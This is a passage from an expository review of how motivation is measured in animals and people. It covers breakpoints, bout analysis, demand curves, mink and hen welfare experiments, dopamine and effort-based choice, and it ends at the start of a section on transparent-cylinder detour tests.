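| Breakpoint (presses) | 163 | 174 |

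The incentive value of corn oil is three times as high, but the breakpoints hardly differ. The equations can explain this. Suppose the requirement stays at *N* presses for every run. The rat can then settle into a steady rhythm only if *N* is less than

(1 − *k*)*a*/δ

Above that limit, each run takes longer than the one before, and pressing gradually stops. The formula has the same form as the simple model's *pV*/κ, with incentive in the numerator and a physical limit in the denominator. It gives similar values for sugar (55 presses) and corn oil (59) because the corn-oil rats' slower presses and longer pauses almost cancel their higher incentive. The real breakpoints are higher because the requirement keeps rising while the rat is still slowing down. If we simulate the actual schedule with these averages, both simulated rats complete the run of 145 presses, but the 40-minute session ends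 before either finishes the next one.

We shouldn't conclude that the rats wanted corn oil three times as much. Late in a session, *T* is much larger than *a*, and the pressing rate depends almost entirely on the ratio *a*/δ, which is only about 43 per cent higher for corn oil. The rest of the difference in *a* depends on δ, and the estimates of δ come largely from early runs of a few presses each. For corn oil, these estimates varied widely between rats, and the difference between the two foods was not statistically significant. If the corn-oil rats could press as fast as the others, their *a* would be nearer 33 than 70.

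Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues also tested THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, which is known to increase appetite. The two higher doses raised *a* for sugar from 23 to about 30 seconds without significantly changing the breakpoint, and the researchers suggest that *a* may be the more sensitive measure. But THC had no detectable effect on *a* for corn oil or food pellets. They tested four parameters and the breakpoint for each of the three foods, and the effect on *a* for sugar was the only significant result in these 15 overall tests, which is about what one would expect by chance. They suggest that THC makes sweet things taste better, which is plausible but needs another experiment.

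The model is much better than the breakpoint at distinguishing slow animals from indifferent ones. It handles arousal less well, because its measure of incentive, *a*, is how long a reward keeps the animal active. A drug that prolonged activity for some other reason could also raise *a*.

### Counting bouts

The other remedy looks at the gaps between individual presses. Rats tend to press in quick bursts, or *bouts*, and do something else in between. Brackney and colleagues describe this with four parameters. After each press, the rat leaves the bout with probability *q* or stays in it with probability 1 − *q*. While it stays, it presses at rate *w*, and after it leaves, it starts new bouts at rate *b*. No gap can be shorter than δ, the time needed to complete a press. The probability density of a gap of τ seconds, for τ of at least δ, is therefore

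(1 − *q*)*w*e^(−*w*(τ − δ)) + *qb*e^(−*b*(τ − δ))

and the average gap is δ + (1 − *q*)/*w* + *q*/*b*. The same average can come from many different combinations, so an overall rate of pressing reveals little about any one of them.

Brackney and colleagues tested six rats on a schedule where a reward became available after an unpredictable wait, averaging two minutes. The rats alternated between a low, light lever and a high, stiff one that they had to rear up to press. They pressed both levers at about the same overall rate. On the stiff lever, δ was about 0.03 seconds longer and the rats started fewer bouts, but they also tended to press faster within each bout, which made up the difference. After 24 hours without food, the rats started more bouts, and none of the other parameters changed significantly.

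The rats were then tested with no food at all, which is also a test of persistence. They gave up mainly by starting bouts less often. Within a bout, the presses stayed about 0.3 seconds apart, while the average gap between bouts grew from about 10 seconds to about 100 by the end of the session. If gaps average 100 seconds and are exponentially distributed, as in the model, 30 per cent of them last more than two minutes and 5 per cent last more than five. A tester using an arbitrary two-minute stopping rule would therefore often record that a rat had quit when it was only between bouts.

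It is uncertain whether rats on a progressive-ratio schedule press in the same kind of bouts. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues point out that their model ignores bouts, so any change in how often bouts start should change δ. Hunger did not change δ in their experiment, which they take as indirect evidence that the pattern of pressing may be different on this schedule.

Bout analysis has more trouble separating motivation from physical effort. A fall in *b* can't by itself show that an animal wants the reward less, because the stiff lever also lowered *b*. Brackney and colleagues therefore count a change as motivational only if *b* changes and the other parameters don't. That rule works for a night without food. But a drug that made a rat both weaker and less interested in food would lengthen δ and lower *b*, just as the stiff lever did, so the rule would miss the loss of interest.

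## Can demand curves separate the value of a reward from its price?

The price of a reward is usually the number of responses needed to earn it. On a progressive-ratio schedule, the price rises while the animal is getting fuller and more tired. Behavioural economists avoid part of this confound by keeping the price fixed for a whole session or day, counting the rewards the animal earns, and repeating this at other prices. A plot of consumption against price is a *demand curve*, and *demand elasticity* is how quickly consumption falls as the price rises.

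Hursh and Roma (2015) explain in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice* that demand is inelastic when consumption falls proportionally less than the price rises, so that total spending goes up. When the price of gasoline in the United States tripled in the 1970s, consumption dropped by only 10 per cent. Monkeys behave similarly with food. As the price of a pellet rose from 10 responses towards 372, they did more work over most of that range. For water sweetened with saccharin, they mostly did less work as the price rose, since they had another source of water. Demand for any reward becomes elastic if the price gets high enough.

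### The exponential demand equation

In 2008 Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg proposed an equation that fits most demand curves well:

log *Q* = log *Q*₀ + *k*(e^(−α*Q*₀*C*) − 1)

- *Q* is consumption, the number of rewards the animal earns.
- *C* is the price of one reward.
- *Q*₀ is consumption when the reward is free. If *C* is zero, the bracket is zero and *Q* equals *Q*₀.
- α is sensitivity to price. The larger it is, the faster consumption falls.
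- *k* is the range of the data in powers of ten. At very high prices the bracket approaches −1, so consumption approaches *Q*₀/10^*k*.

Suppose two rats would each eat 100 free pellets a day, and *k* is 2. The first rat's α is 0.0001 and the second's is 0.0002. At 10 presses per pellet, α*Q*₀*C* is 0.1 for the first rat and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, so log *Q* is 2 − 0.19 = 1.81 and the rat earns about 65 pellets a day.

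| | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets when free | 100 | 100 |
| Pellets at 10 presses each | 65 | 43 |
| Pellets at 100 presses each | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Price at which total work peaks (presses) | 29 | 14.5 |
| Total work at that price (presses) | 910 | 455 |
| Essential value | 35 | 18 |

When food is free, the rats look equally motivated, but at 10 presses per pellet one eats 50% more than the other. Describing the "strength" of a goal therefore takes at least two measures: how much of the reward the agent consumes when it is free, and how much of that consumption remains as the price rises. A reward can be high on one measure and low on the other. A diabetic wants only a little insulin each day but will pay almost anything for it, while a party guest may eat a whole bowl of free peanuts but not buy any.

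*Essential value*, in the last row of the table, is Hursh's summary of the second number:

EV = 1/(100α*k*^1.5)

Hursh and Roma intend essential value to be a property of the commodity that doesn't depend on portion size, so the equation multiplies the price by *Q*₀. If the tester cuts every pellet in half, the first rat needs 200 of them to eat as much as before, and 5 presses per half-pellet is the same price as 10 per whole pellet. The product *Q*₀*C* is 1,000 in both cases, so the equation predicts that the rat will earn 65 per cent of its free ration either way. Without *Q*₀ in the exponent, α would change with pellet size. The 100 in the formula for essential value comes from the same adjustment, which measures price as the work needed to earn 1 per cent of *Q*₀.

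Hursh and Roma report that a single α fitted the data from two groups of rats, one that earned one pellet each time they completed the required responses and one that earned two. In monkeys that worked for injections of three anaesthetic drugs, α was the same across different doses of each drug. The essential values were 252 for ketamine, 212 for phencyclidine and 51 for dizocilpine, although dizocilpine is by far the most potent by weight. However, adjusting for reward size doesn't always work. Hens that got less time at the feeder each time they completed the required responses have shown a higher essential value for the same food.

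The value of α also depends on *k*, which the researcher often chooses. If someone describes the first rat with a *k* of 3 instead of 2, and keeps its work peaking at 29 presses per pellet, α drops from 0.0001 to about 0.00006, even though the rat is just as sensitive to price. Researchers can therefore compare values of α only when *k* is the same, and *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* describes using one *k* for all animals and sessions as the standard procedure. The factor *k*^1.5 in essential value is meant to allow comparisons across experiments, and in this example essential value falls only from 35 to about 33.

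The equation predicts that an animal never quits, which is an odd feature for a study of persistence. With *k* at 2, a rat that eats 100 pellets a day when they are free is predicted to keep earning at least about one a day, however high the price. Real animals do stop, so some consumption values are zero. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers must drop these values, replace them with small numbers, or fit a version of the equation that predicts *Q* instead of log *Q*.

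### What sensitivity to price includes

Institutes for Behavior Resources, the Baltimore organisation where Hursh works, presents the separation of baseline consumption from price sensitivity as the model's main innovation. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate value from cost, because price is measured in presses and α depends on how much each press costs the animal.

Suppose an injury makes each press twice as unpleasant for a rat, so that ten presses are now as unpleasant as twenty were before. Replacing *C* with 2*C* in the equation has the same effect as doubling α, so the essential value of the pellets falls by half even though the rat wants them as much as ever. In the simple model of quitting, α rises with κ and falls with *V*, and a tester can't tell from a demand curve which of them has changed. *Measuring behaviour* gives a real example with mink, whose demand for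 food fell more steeply when they had to pull a chain than when they had to press a lever.

The same caution applies to *Use of the Exponential and Exponentiated Demand Equations* (Fragale, Beck and Pang, 2017), in which rats could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a lever. The required number of presses ranged from 1 to 32, and consumption was the share of trials on which a rat succeeded. Wistar Kyoto rats, a strain prone to anxiety, had a lower α than ordinary Sprague Dawley rats but about the same *Q*₀. Fragale and colleagues take *Q*₀ to measure relief and α to measure motivation, and conclude that the anxious strain is more motivated to escape but does not find escape more of a relief.

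That may be right, but success rates can't exceed 100%, and the experimenters excluded rats that failed more than a tenth of their training trials. Both strains probably started close to that limit, where a difference in relief would be hard to see. A lower α could also mean that the anxious rats found pressing easier. When the reward itself changes, *Q*₀ and essential value often change together. In *Complex 33-beam simulated galactic cosmic radiation exposure impacts cognitive function* (Desai, Kangas and colleagues, 2023), both were higher when mice worked for richer milk.

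### Do breakpoints agree with demand curves?

Demand curves take many sessions, so it would be convenient if a breakpoint gave the same information. Lambert, Osina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand* with 96 adults with disabilities. Nearly all of them rolled a die to earn morsels of a favourite food or 30 seconds of music. In the progressive-ratio sessions, the number of rolls required for each reward rose by three after every second reward. In the demand sessions, it stayed the same within a session and rose by three between sessions, until the person did less total work than in the previous session.

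People with higher breakpoints consumed more when a reward required one response (a correlation of 0.82) and did more work at their peak (0.75). But breakpoints were almost uncorrelated with the price at which people's work peaked (0.09). The progressive-ratio sessions also gave a direct estimate of that price, which was correct for 8 people, too high for 64 and too low for 24.

Lambert and colleagues conclude that a breakpoint indicates how much behaviour a reward will support, not how elastic the demand for it is. Four of their participants show how much these measures can differ. Two worked most at a price of 4 and two at a price of 13. In each pair, one person made more than 400 responses at that price and the other made fewer than 30.

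Breakpoints may follow essential value better than the near-zero correlation suggests. In the exponential equation with *k* at 2, work peaks at a price of about 0.29/(α*Q*₀), and the total work at that price is about 0.09/α. The peak price depends on how much a person would take for free, but the peak amount of work does not. If two people have the same α but one eats twice as many free morsels, that person's work will peak at half the price but reach the same amount. Peak work is therefore a better guide to essential value than peak price, and breakpoints predicted peak work well. However, Lambert and colleagues took the peaks directly from the sessions and didn't test this explanation.

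Their measure of the peak price was also rough. They ran one session at each price and stopped after the first drop in total work, so boredom in a single session could have set a person's peak too low. 45 of the 96 people consumed more when each reward required one response than when it was free, which the equation doesn't allow. For these people, at least, consumption in a single free session was a poor measure of *Q*₀.

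### Food as a yardstick

Animal-welfare researchers need to know how much a captive animal wants something its cage lacks. The weight a hen will push to reach a nest means little alone, because hens differ in strength and in how much they mind pushing. So researchers also measure how much weight the same hen will push to reach food, and compare the two.

In the simple model, an animal's quitting points for a resource R and for food F are *p*_R*V*_R/κ and *p*_F*V*_F/κ. Dividing the first by the second gives

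*n\**_R / *n\**_F = *p*_R*V*_R / (*p*_F*V*_F)

The cost per unit of work, κ, cancels out of the ratio, and so do the chances of success if they are the same for both rewards, which leaves *V*_R/*V*_F. Agents A and D from the model of quitting both value a goal at 10 but quit after 9 and 3 units of work. If food is worth 20 to each, A will do 18 units for food and D will do 6. Both ratios are 0.5, so the difference in cost sensitivity no longer misleads the tester. The ratio still doesn't show which of two agents wants the goal more, since agent C, which values the goal at only 4, also has a ratio of 0.5 if it values food at 8.

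The best-known experiments of this kind used farmed mink. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough housed 16 mink in cages with doors to seven compartments, and weighted the doors with up to 1.25 kg. They describe the work in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, and *Nature* published it in 2001 as *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. A pool of water ranked first on all four of their measures: total work, the greatest weight pushed, the area under the demand curve, and the inelasticity of demand.

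The mink did not have to work for food in the home cage, so this experiment could not compare how hard they would work for food and for the other resources. Instead, the researchers blocked access to some of the resources for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent without food and by 34 per cent without the pool, but did not rise when they blocked a spare nest or an empty compartment. The manuscript reports no significant difference between the increases for food and the pool, but the test statistic it gives (*t* = 2.47) would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the statistic or the reported result is probably a mistake.

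In a second experiment, with 16 more mink, the researchers also put the food behind a door and raised the weights to up to 3 kg. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, report that mink opened heavier doors to reach food and swimming water than to reach the other resources. These are the average maximum weights.

| Resource | Heaviest door pushed (g) | Divided by food |
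|---|---|---|
| Food | 2,062 | 1 |
| Swimming bath | 2,000 | 0.97 |
| Sight of neighbours | 1,687 | 0.82 |
| Novel object | 1,625 | 0.79 |
| Bowl of water | 1,594 | 0.77 |
| Tunnel | 1,312 | 0.64 |
| Toys | 1,281 | 0.62 |

Cooper and Mason prefer the maximum price to elasticity because an animal that has to work to get through a door can make fewer visits and stay longer each time. *Demand for Nest Boxes in Laying Hens* (Cooper and Appleby, 1996) found something similar in hens that had to squeeze through a gap to reach a nest. Between two hours and half an hour before laying, they went in about 28 times when the gap was 220 mm wide and not at all when it was 95 mm, narrower than a hen. All 16 still kept trying until they got in, and laid their eggs there, so a tester who only counted those visits would wrongly think that the hens could easily do without a nest. The maximum price may also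 be more robust in other ways. In *Is out of sight out of mind*, it was the only one of five measures that stayed the same whether or not mink could see or smell the resources from the door.

### When the ratio misleads

The rankings in the mink experiment are more trustworthy than the ratios. The model assumes that effort rises in proportion to the door's weight, but pushing a 2 kg door is probably more than twice as hard as pushing a 1 kg one. If effort rises with the square of the weight, toys are worth 39 per cent as much as food to a mink, not 62 per cent, but the order of the resources stays the same.

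The scores at the top of the table have a more serious problem. A mink with no other source of food has good reason to push the heaviest door it can, so the weight it pushes for food may measure its strength. Any other reward it wanted enough to push that hard for would then score close to 1, even if it was worth only half as much as food. The average female in the first experiment weighed about 1 kg and the average male about 1.8 kg, so 2 kg doors may well have been near the limit for many of them. The experiment is good evidence that mink want to swim, but weaker evidence that they want to swim as much as they want to eat.

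Olsson and Keeling (2002) measured that limit directly in *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*. They first found how much resistance each of eight hens could overcome, then tested how hard the hens would push to reach a perch at night. This method accounts for differences in strength between hens and can show when a hen is already pushing as hard as she can, but it can't show how much harder she would have pushed if she had been stronger.

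Differences in the chance of success can also distort the ratio. In 1986 Marian Dawkins and T. Beardsley trained hens to peck a key for food but couldn't train them to peck one for litter, which on its own would suggest that the value of litter is near zero. But in *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (Matthews, Temple and Foster, 1994), hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. A hen may find it harder to learn that pecking produces litter than that it produces food. Until she learns this, her *p* for litter is low, however much she wants litter.

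Food is not a fixed standard for measuring the value of other rewards, because an animal works harder for it as it gets hungrier. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, tested 12 hens with a door that opened after a fixed amount of pushing, and measured how fast each hen did that work. The hens worked faster for a nest as laying approached, and faster to return to a pen with food the longer they had been away from it. Forty minutes before laying, they worked about as fast for the nest as they did for the food pen after four hours away. Twenty minutes before laying, they worked even faster for the nest. A tester could therefore make the nest look more or less valuable than food by choosing when to test each one.

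Cooper and Appleby conclude that a hen values a nest just before laying more than she values food after four hours without it. But they measured how fast hens worked, not the point at which they would quit, and a hen about to lay has a deadline. She loses little by eating twenty minutes later, whereas a nest is not much use to her once she has laid the egg elsewhere. She might therefore hurry more for the nest even if she would give up more for the food.

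The essential value of food also depends on whether the animal can get it elsewhere. Researchers call a set-up a *closed economy* if the animal must earn all of its food in the experiment, and an *open economy* if it also gets some outside. Hursh and Roma describe a monkey that worked for food during a 12-hour period. When it could get more food afterwards for little work, its α was 2.5 times as high, so the essential value of the food it worked for during the period fell by 60 per cent. Suppose that a bath is worth half as much as food to an animal in a closed economy. If the tester starts providing food for little work after each session and nothing else changes, the ratio of the bath's value to the food's rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The bath then appears to be worth more than food, although the animal's liking for the bath and its need to eat have not changed.

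Experience also affects how much an animal values a reward. According to *To swim or not to swim*, a review by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), most mink work hard for a bath, but some never use one. Removing a bath can cause short-term stress in mink that have had one, while mink that have never had one show no consistent signs of missing it. Vinke and colleagues think that mink probably have no innate need for swimming water and that having a bath creates the desire for it. If so, the mink that pushed 2 kg doors to reach a pool may have wanted to swim partly because the experiment had given them one.

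## Can an animal want a reward and still not work for it?

A rat that hates pressing levers and a rat that doesn't care much for the food can have the same demand curve. One way to tell them apart is to add a second food that the rat can get without working. A rat that has lost interest in food should neglect both, while a rat that has only become less willing to work should switch to the food that takes no work.

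In 1991 the neuroscientist John Salamone and his colleagues used this design to study dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Many researchers then thought that dopamine made food, sex and drugs rewarding.

### The lever and the free food

*Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (Salamone, 1998) describes experiments in which hungry rats could press a lever five times for a pellet they liked, or eat ordinary laboratory chow that was always available. Untreated rats got most of their food from the lever and ate hardly any chow. After an injection of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, they pressed much less and ate much more chow. The same thing happened when the researchers used a toxin to deplete dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the front of the brain.

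Simple loss of appetite can't explain this, because the rats ate more chow. When the researchers fed undrugged rats beforehand, both pressing and chow-eating fell. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) describe two further controls in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*. When both foods were free, low doses of haloperidol didn't change how much the rats ate in total or their preference for the pellets. Several kinds of appetite suppressant also reduced pressing, but without increasing chow-eating.

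The rats could also still press. In *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Depletions in Rats Affect Relative Response Allocation*, Cousins and Salamone (1994) tested dopamine-depleted rats with chow on three days of each week and without it on the two days in between. The rats pressed far less than before the depletion on days with chow, but not significantly less on days without it. The most severely depleted rats pressed a little less on the days without chow too, so the toxin may have had some effect on movement.

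Another experiment varied the number of presses per pellet and offered no chow. Depletion had no significant effect when a pellet took one press, but a growing effect at 4, 16 and 64 presses. Feeding rats beforehand cut pressing by 50 to 60 per cent at all four requirements. Unlike feeding, then, depletion does not reduce the number of pellets a rat wants until each pellet takes more presses.

Later results are mixed. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants on effort-related choice behaviour*, haloperidol reduced pressing but did not increase chow-eating. Tetrabenazine, which depletes dopamine, reduced pressing and increased chow-eating.

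### The barrier in the maze

Salamone's group found the same pattern in a task much closer to a classic persistence test. Salamone (1994), in *Anhedonia or Anergia*, describes a T-shaped maze with four pellets in one arm and two in the other. For some rats, a 44 cm high barrier stood in front of the four pellets. Neither haloperidol nor dopamine depletion affected which arm the rats chose when there was no barrier, but treated rats chose the four pellets less often when there was one.

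These rats could still climb, though a tester might conclude otherwise. Cousins (1996), in *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Depletions Alter Relative Response Allocation in a T-Maze Cost/Benefit Task*, checked this by leaving the other arm empty for a separate group. Depletion had only a modest effect on how often the rats in this group climbed, and the effect was gone by the second week. When the other arm held two pellets, depleted rats kept avoiding the barrier for all three weeks of testing. In a later mouse study cited by Salamone and colleagues, haloperidol didn't affect choice when both arms had a barrier.

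So whether a depleted rat climbed depended largely on what it could get without climbing. This opportunity cost also affects undrugged rats. Salamone and colleagues found that eight normal rats pressed much less in a progressive-ratio session when free chow was available.

### Wanting and liking

If a depleted rat still prefers the pellets, it presumably still enjoys them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that dopamine is needed for wanting a reward but not for liking it. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting a reward. *Wanting*, which they also call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or a sign of it has on behaviour. The two usually occur together. Berridge and Robinson were arguing against the psychologist Roy Wise's older theory that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward.

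To measure how much a rat likes a taste, researchers put a solution straight into its mouth and watch its reaction. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues at sugar, and gape and shake their heads at something bitter. The rat does no work for the taste, so its reaction doesn't depend on its willingness to work. Salamone cites Berridge's finding that depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens leaves the positive reactions to sugar intact. Salamone and colleagues describe a similar result with the drug tetrabenazine. Rats given the drug pressed less for a strong sugar solution and drank more of a weak one that was free. But they still preferred the strong solution when both were free, and their positive reactions to sugar were as strong as before.

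A rat that has been ill after a sweet taste will gape at it, so these reactions are not just a reflex to sugar. They are good evidence that the rats still liked the food. It is harder to establish whether the rats still wanted it, in Berridge and Robinson's sense.

### Does dopamine change cost or value?

*Putting desire on a budget* describes two theories of how dopamine changes the quitting point, *pV*/κ. According to incentive-salience theory, dopamine raises *V* by making the benefit seem larger. According to Salamone, dopamine lowers κ by making animals less sensitive to the cost. Under both theories, more dopamine should raise the breakpoint.

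The lever-or-chow experiment was meant to improve on the breakpoint, but it has much the same problem. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a rat, chow is worth 6, and each press costs 0.5. If a pellet takes five presses, its net value is 7.5, so the rat presses. If losing dopamine doubles the cost of a press, the pellet's net value falls to 5, below the chow's 6. If it instead halves the value of all food, the pellet's net value falls to 2.5, below the chow's 3. The rat switches to chow in both cases, so the switch doesn't show whether the rat wants food less or finds pressing more costly.

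| | Normal rat | Presses cost double | All food has half the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever and free chow | 7.5 against 6: presses | 5 against 6: eats chow | 2.5 against 3: eats chow |
| Lever only | 7.5: presses | 5: presses | 2.5: presses |
| Both foods free | 10 against 6: prefers pellets | 10 against 6: prefers pellets | 5 against 3: prefers pellets |

The two changes produce the same choices in every condition. With chow available, the rat's quitting point is (*V*_pellet − *V*_chow)/κ, which is 8 presses for the normal rat and 4 after either change. The controls rule out the possibility that the rat is full or can no longer tell good food from bad, but not that every food has lost the same share of its value to the rat.

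A better argument for the cost theory is that dopamine drugs don't affect every kind of work equally. Salamone and colleagues cite experiments in which dopamine blockers made rats avoid physical effort but not mental effort. If the drugs had made all rewards less appealing, the rats should have avoided both. However, Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues think the difference probably reflects the tasks and brain regions involved (*Neurochemical drivers of effort*, 2026). They also review studies in which dopamine drugs changed people's willingness to do demanding mental tasks.

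The best evidence for the value theory comes from recording dopamine directly. *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* (Walton and Bouret, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue told an animal how much reward was available and how much work it would take. In one study of monkeys, 47 per cent of dopamine neurons responded to the size of the reward and only 13 per cent to the effort. This might have been because the monkeys' willingness to work also depended more on reward than on effort, but a second study found a similar imbalance when both mattered equally to the monkeys.

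Gan and colleagues did a comparable experiment with rats. The standard option was 16 presses for one pellet, and the alternative was either 16 presses for four pellets or 2 presses for one pellet. The rats preferred both alternatives to the standard option, by about the same amount. The larger reward reliably increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, whereas the lower number of presses did so only in rats with little training. In a companion study, the cue for a large reward that took more work released more dopamine than the cue for a small reward that took less, even when the rats chose the small one. Dopamine therefore can't be a signal of an option's value minus the effort it requires.

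Walton and Bouret conclude that dopamine promotes effort in proportion to the expected reward. This account is well supported for the rapid dopamine signals that follow a cue, but drugs and toxins change dopamine for hours or weeks, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile. A signal that mostly tracks reward could still affect how much a given amount of effort deters the animal.

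### Could the animals just be slower?

A third theory concerns vigour, which is how fast or forcefully an animal acts. Yael Niv and colleagues suggested that the background level of dopamine signals the average rate of reward an animal is getting, the same rate used in the marginal value theorem. When this rate is high, the animal misses more reward by being slow, so it should act faster.

In a simple version of the idea, a press that takes τ seconds costs *c*/τ in exertion, because fast movements are harder, and *R*τ in lost time, where *R* is the average rate of reward. The total is smallest when

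τ = √(*c*/*R*)

If low dopamine makes a rat act as though *R* were a quarter of its true value, the rat will take twice as long over each press. According to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?*, Niv's framework also explains why dopamine depletion has little effect when a reward takes few presses and a large effect when it takes many.

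Dopamine affects how quickly and forcefully animals and people work for rewards. Rats depleted of dopamine leave longer gaps between lever presses. In *The effects of haloperidol on motor vigour and movement fusion during sequential reaching*, haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, slowed people only when they were working for a reward. In *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine, made people apply more force when pursuing large rewards.

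It is less clear that slowness explains the rats' choices. At the best speed, the total cost of a press is 2√(*cR*), which falls when *R* falls. A rat that underestimates *R* should press more slowly but find the total cost of each press lower, so it has no obvious reason to give up the lever for chow. The timing in the maze doesn't fit this explanation either. According to *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices*, depleted rats were slow to open the start door with or without a barrier, but this slowness soon wore off, while their avoidance of the barrier lasted for weeks.

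### Holding the reward constant

A tester needs an independent measure of κ to separate cost from value, but the main evidence of how hard an animal finds a task is which rewards it will do the task for. In *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors on Effort-Based vs Value-based Decision Making*, Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this problem by offering mice two kinds of work for the same reward.

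A mouse could earn a drop of milk by pressing one lever a set number of times, from 1 to 160, or by holding another lever down for 5 or 10 seconds. The milk was the same either way, so its value cancels out. If a press costs κ_p and a second of holding costs κ_h, a mouse should be indifferent between a hold of *h* seconds and

*n* = κ_h*h*/κ_p

presses. As expected, the mice would do more presses to avoid a 10-second hold than a 5-second one. Haloperidol lowered the number of presses at which they were indifferent, so pressing had become more costly relative to holding.

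In a second task, mice chose between two different rewards, both earned by pressing. Five presses earned some sugar solution, and 10 to 80 presses earned a sugar pellet. The mice would press more for the pellet when the solution was weaker, so their choices depended on the rewards' value. Haloperidol had no effect on these choices. Bailey and colleagues conclude that blocking this type of dopamine receptor affects decisions about effort but not about value.

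The first task is good evidence that haloperidol can change choices without changing the value of the reward. But the drug also made the mice slower to complete a set of presses and, if anything, quicker to complete a hold. They may have avoided pressing because it now took longer, which would be a change in ability or vigour as much as in willingness.

The second task is also awkward for the cost theory. In the simple model, a mouse should be indifferent between the solution and the pellet when the pellet costs

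*n* = 5 + (*V*_pellet − *V*_solution)/κ_p

presses. If haloperidol makes each press more costly, this number should fall too. It would stay the same if mice compared the value they get per press, because κ_p would then cancel out. Without knowing how mice combine cost and value, we can't tell whether the result counts for or against a rise in κ_p.

Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort, timing and choice*, gave rats GBR-12909, which keeps dopamine active for longer. The drug had no effect on the standard lever-or-chow task, but it increased pressing when the task required eight presses instead of five and included a light signal and a 30-second wait between trials. It did not restart pressing in rats that had learned that the lever no longer produced food. This last result counts against the idea that dopamine simply makes rats press more. It doesn't help us choose between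 the cost and value explanations, because if *p* is zero, the quitting point is zero whatever *V* and κ are.

Their results also show that the details of a task matter a great deal. Amphetamine reduced pressing in the standard version and increased it in the new one. In mice, haloperidol impaired performance on the new task even without chow, unlike the dopamine depletion that Cousins and Salamone had tested in rats.

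### Effort choices in people

Researchers can tell people the reward, the effort and the odds before each choice, and vary them separately. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes one widely used task. The easy option offers $1.00 for 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the dominant hand's index finger. The hard option offers $1.24 to $4.30 for 100 presses in 21 seconds with the other hand's little finger. The chance of being paid is 12, 50 or 88 per cent. Choosing the hard option adds between about 3 cents and $2.90 to a person's expected winnings, assuming they would complete whichever task they chose. People with more symptoms of anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, choose the hard option less often.

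From enough such choices, a researcher can estimate separately how much weight a person gives to reward and to effort. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) did this for people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells. Those who also had depression were less willing to work. In the model, this was because they gave less weight to reward, while their weight on effort was no different from that of the other groups. So low persistence in these patients does seem to reflect a lower *V*.

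Blocking dopamine has smaller and less consistent effects in healthy people than in rats. In *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making in humans*, Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues (2024) asked 62 people to choose between a small reward for a weak squeeze of a handle and a larger one for a harder squeeze. They chose the harder squeeze 79.2 per cent of the time on a placebo and 74.3 per cent on haloperidol, a dopamine blocker. In a separate task, delays deterred them less on haloperidol than on the placebo, so the drug did not make every drawback a stronger deterrent.

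In Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues' model, the change is partly due to effort, which deterred people an estimated eighth or so more on the drug, although the range of uncertainty just included no change. People also chose more randomly on the drug, according to the model. Random choices pull any percentage towards 50, so this alone would make hard squeezes rarer. As a rough guide, if all the choices were equally difficult, the estimated increase in randomness would lower 79 per cent to about 76, more than half of the observed drop.

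Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, found no change in willingness to make an effort. They gave 23 people sulpiride, another dopamine blocker, and 19 a placebo. Participants had to learn which of two pictures was more likely to bring a reward. Choosing one picture took a light squeeze, and choosing the other took 44 per cent of their maximum force. The two groups chose the harder option about equally often and squeezed equally hard. But the placebo group learned more from a success after a hard squeeze than after a light one, and the sulpiride group didn't. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest effect on willingness. If the learning result holds up, though, dopamine may also affect how past effort shapes an agent's beliefs about what is worth trying.

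The barrier maze is a problem for persistence tests whether or not dopamine turns out to affect cost, value and vigour to different degrees in different tasks. A dopamine-depleted rat that turns away from the barrier looks as if it doesn't care about the four pellets. If the tester removes the barrier, the rat goes to the four pellets as readily as a normal rat does, so it must still prefer four pellets to two. But this doesn't show how strong the preference is, because without the barrier even a slight preference is enough to make the rat choose them.

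## When does a failed detour show lack of ability?

A dopamine-depleted rat that avoids a barrier can usually climb it. Many animals fail detour tests in a different way, by heading straight for the food. When the barrier is transparent, the animal has to move away from food it can see, and it may peck or paw at the barrier instead. Psychologists usually explain this as a lack of *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a direct but useless response. If they are right, the animal wants the food but lacks an ability it needs to get it. But an animal might also fail because it has no experience with clear plastic, or because it wants the food so much that it can't hold back.

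### The transparent cylinder

Researchers first used the task to study how inhibition develops in human infants and young monkeys. The version they now use to compare species needs only a hollow cylinder, open at both ends. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque cylinder while the animal watches, and the animal learns to reach in at one end.
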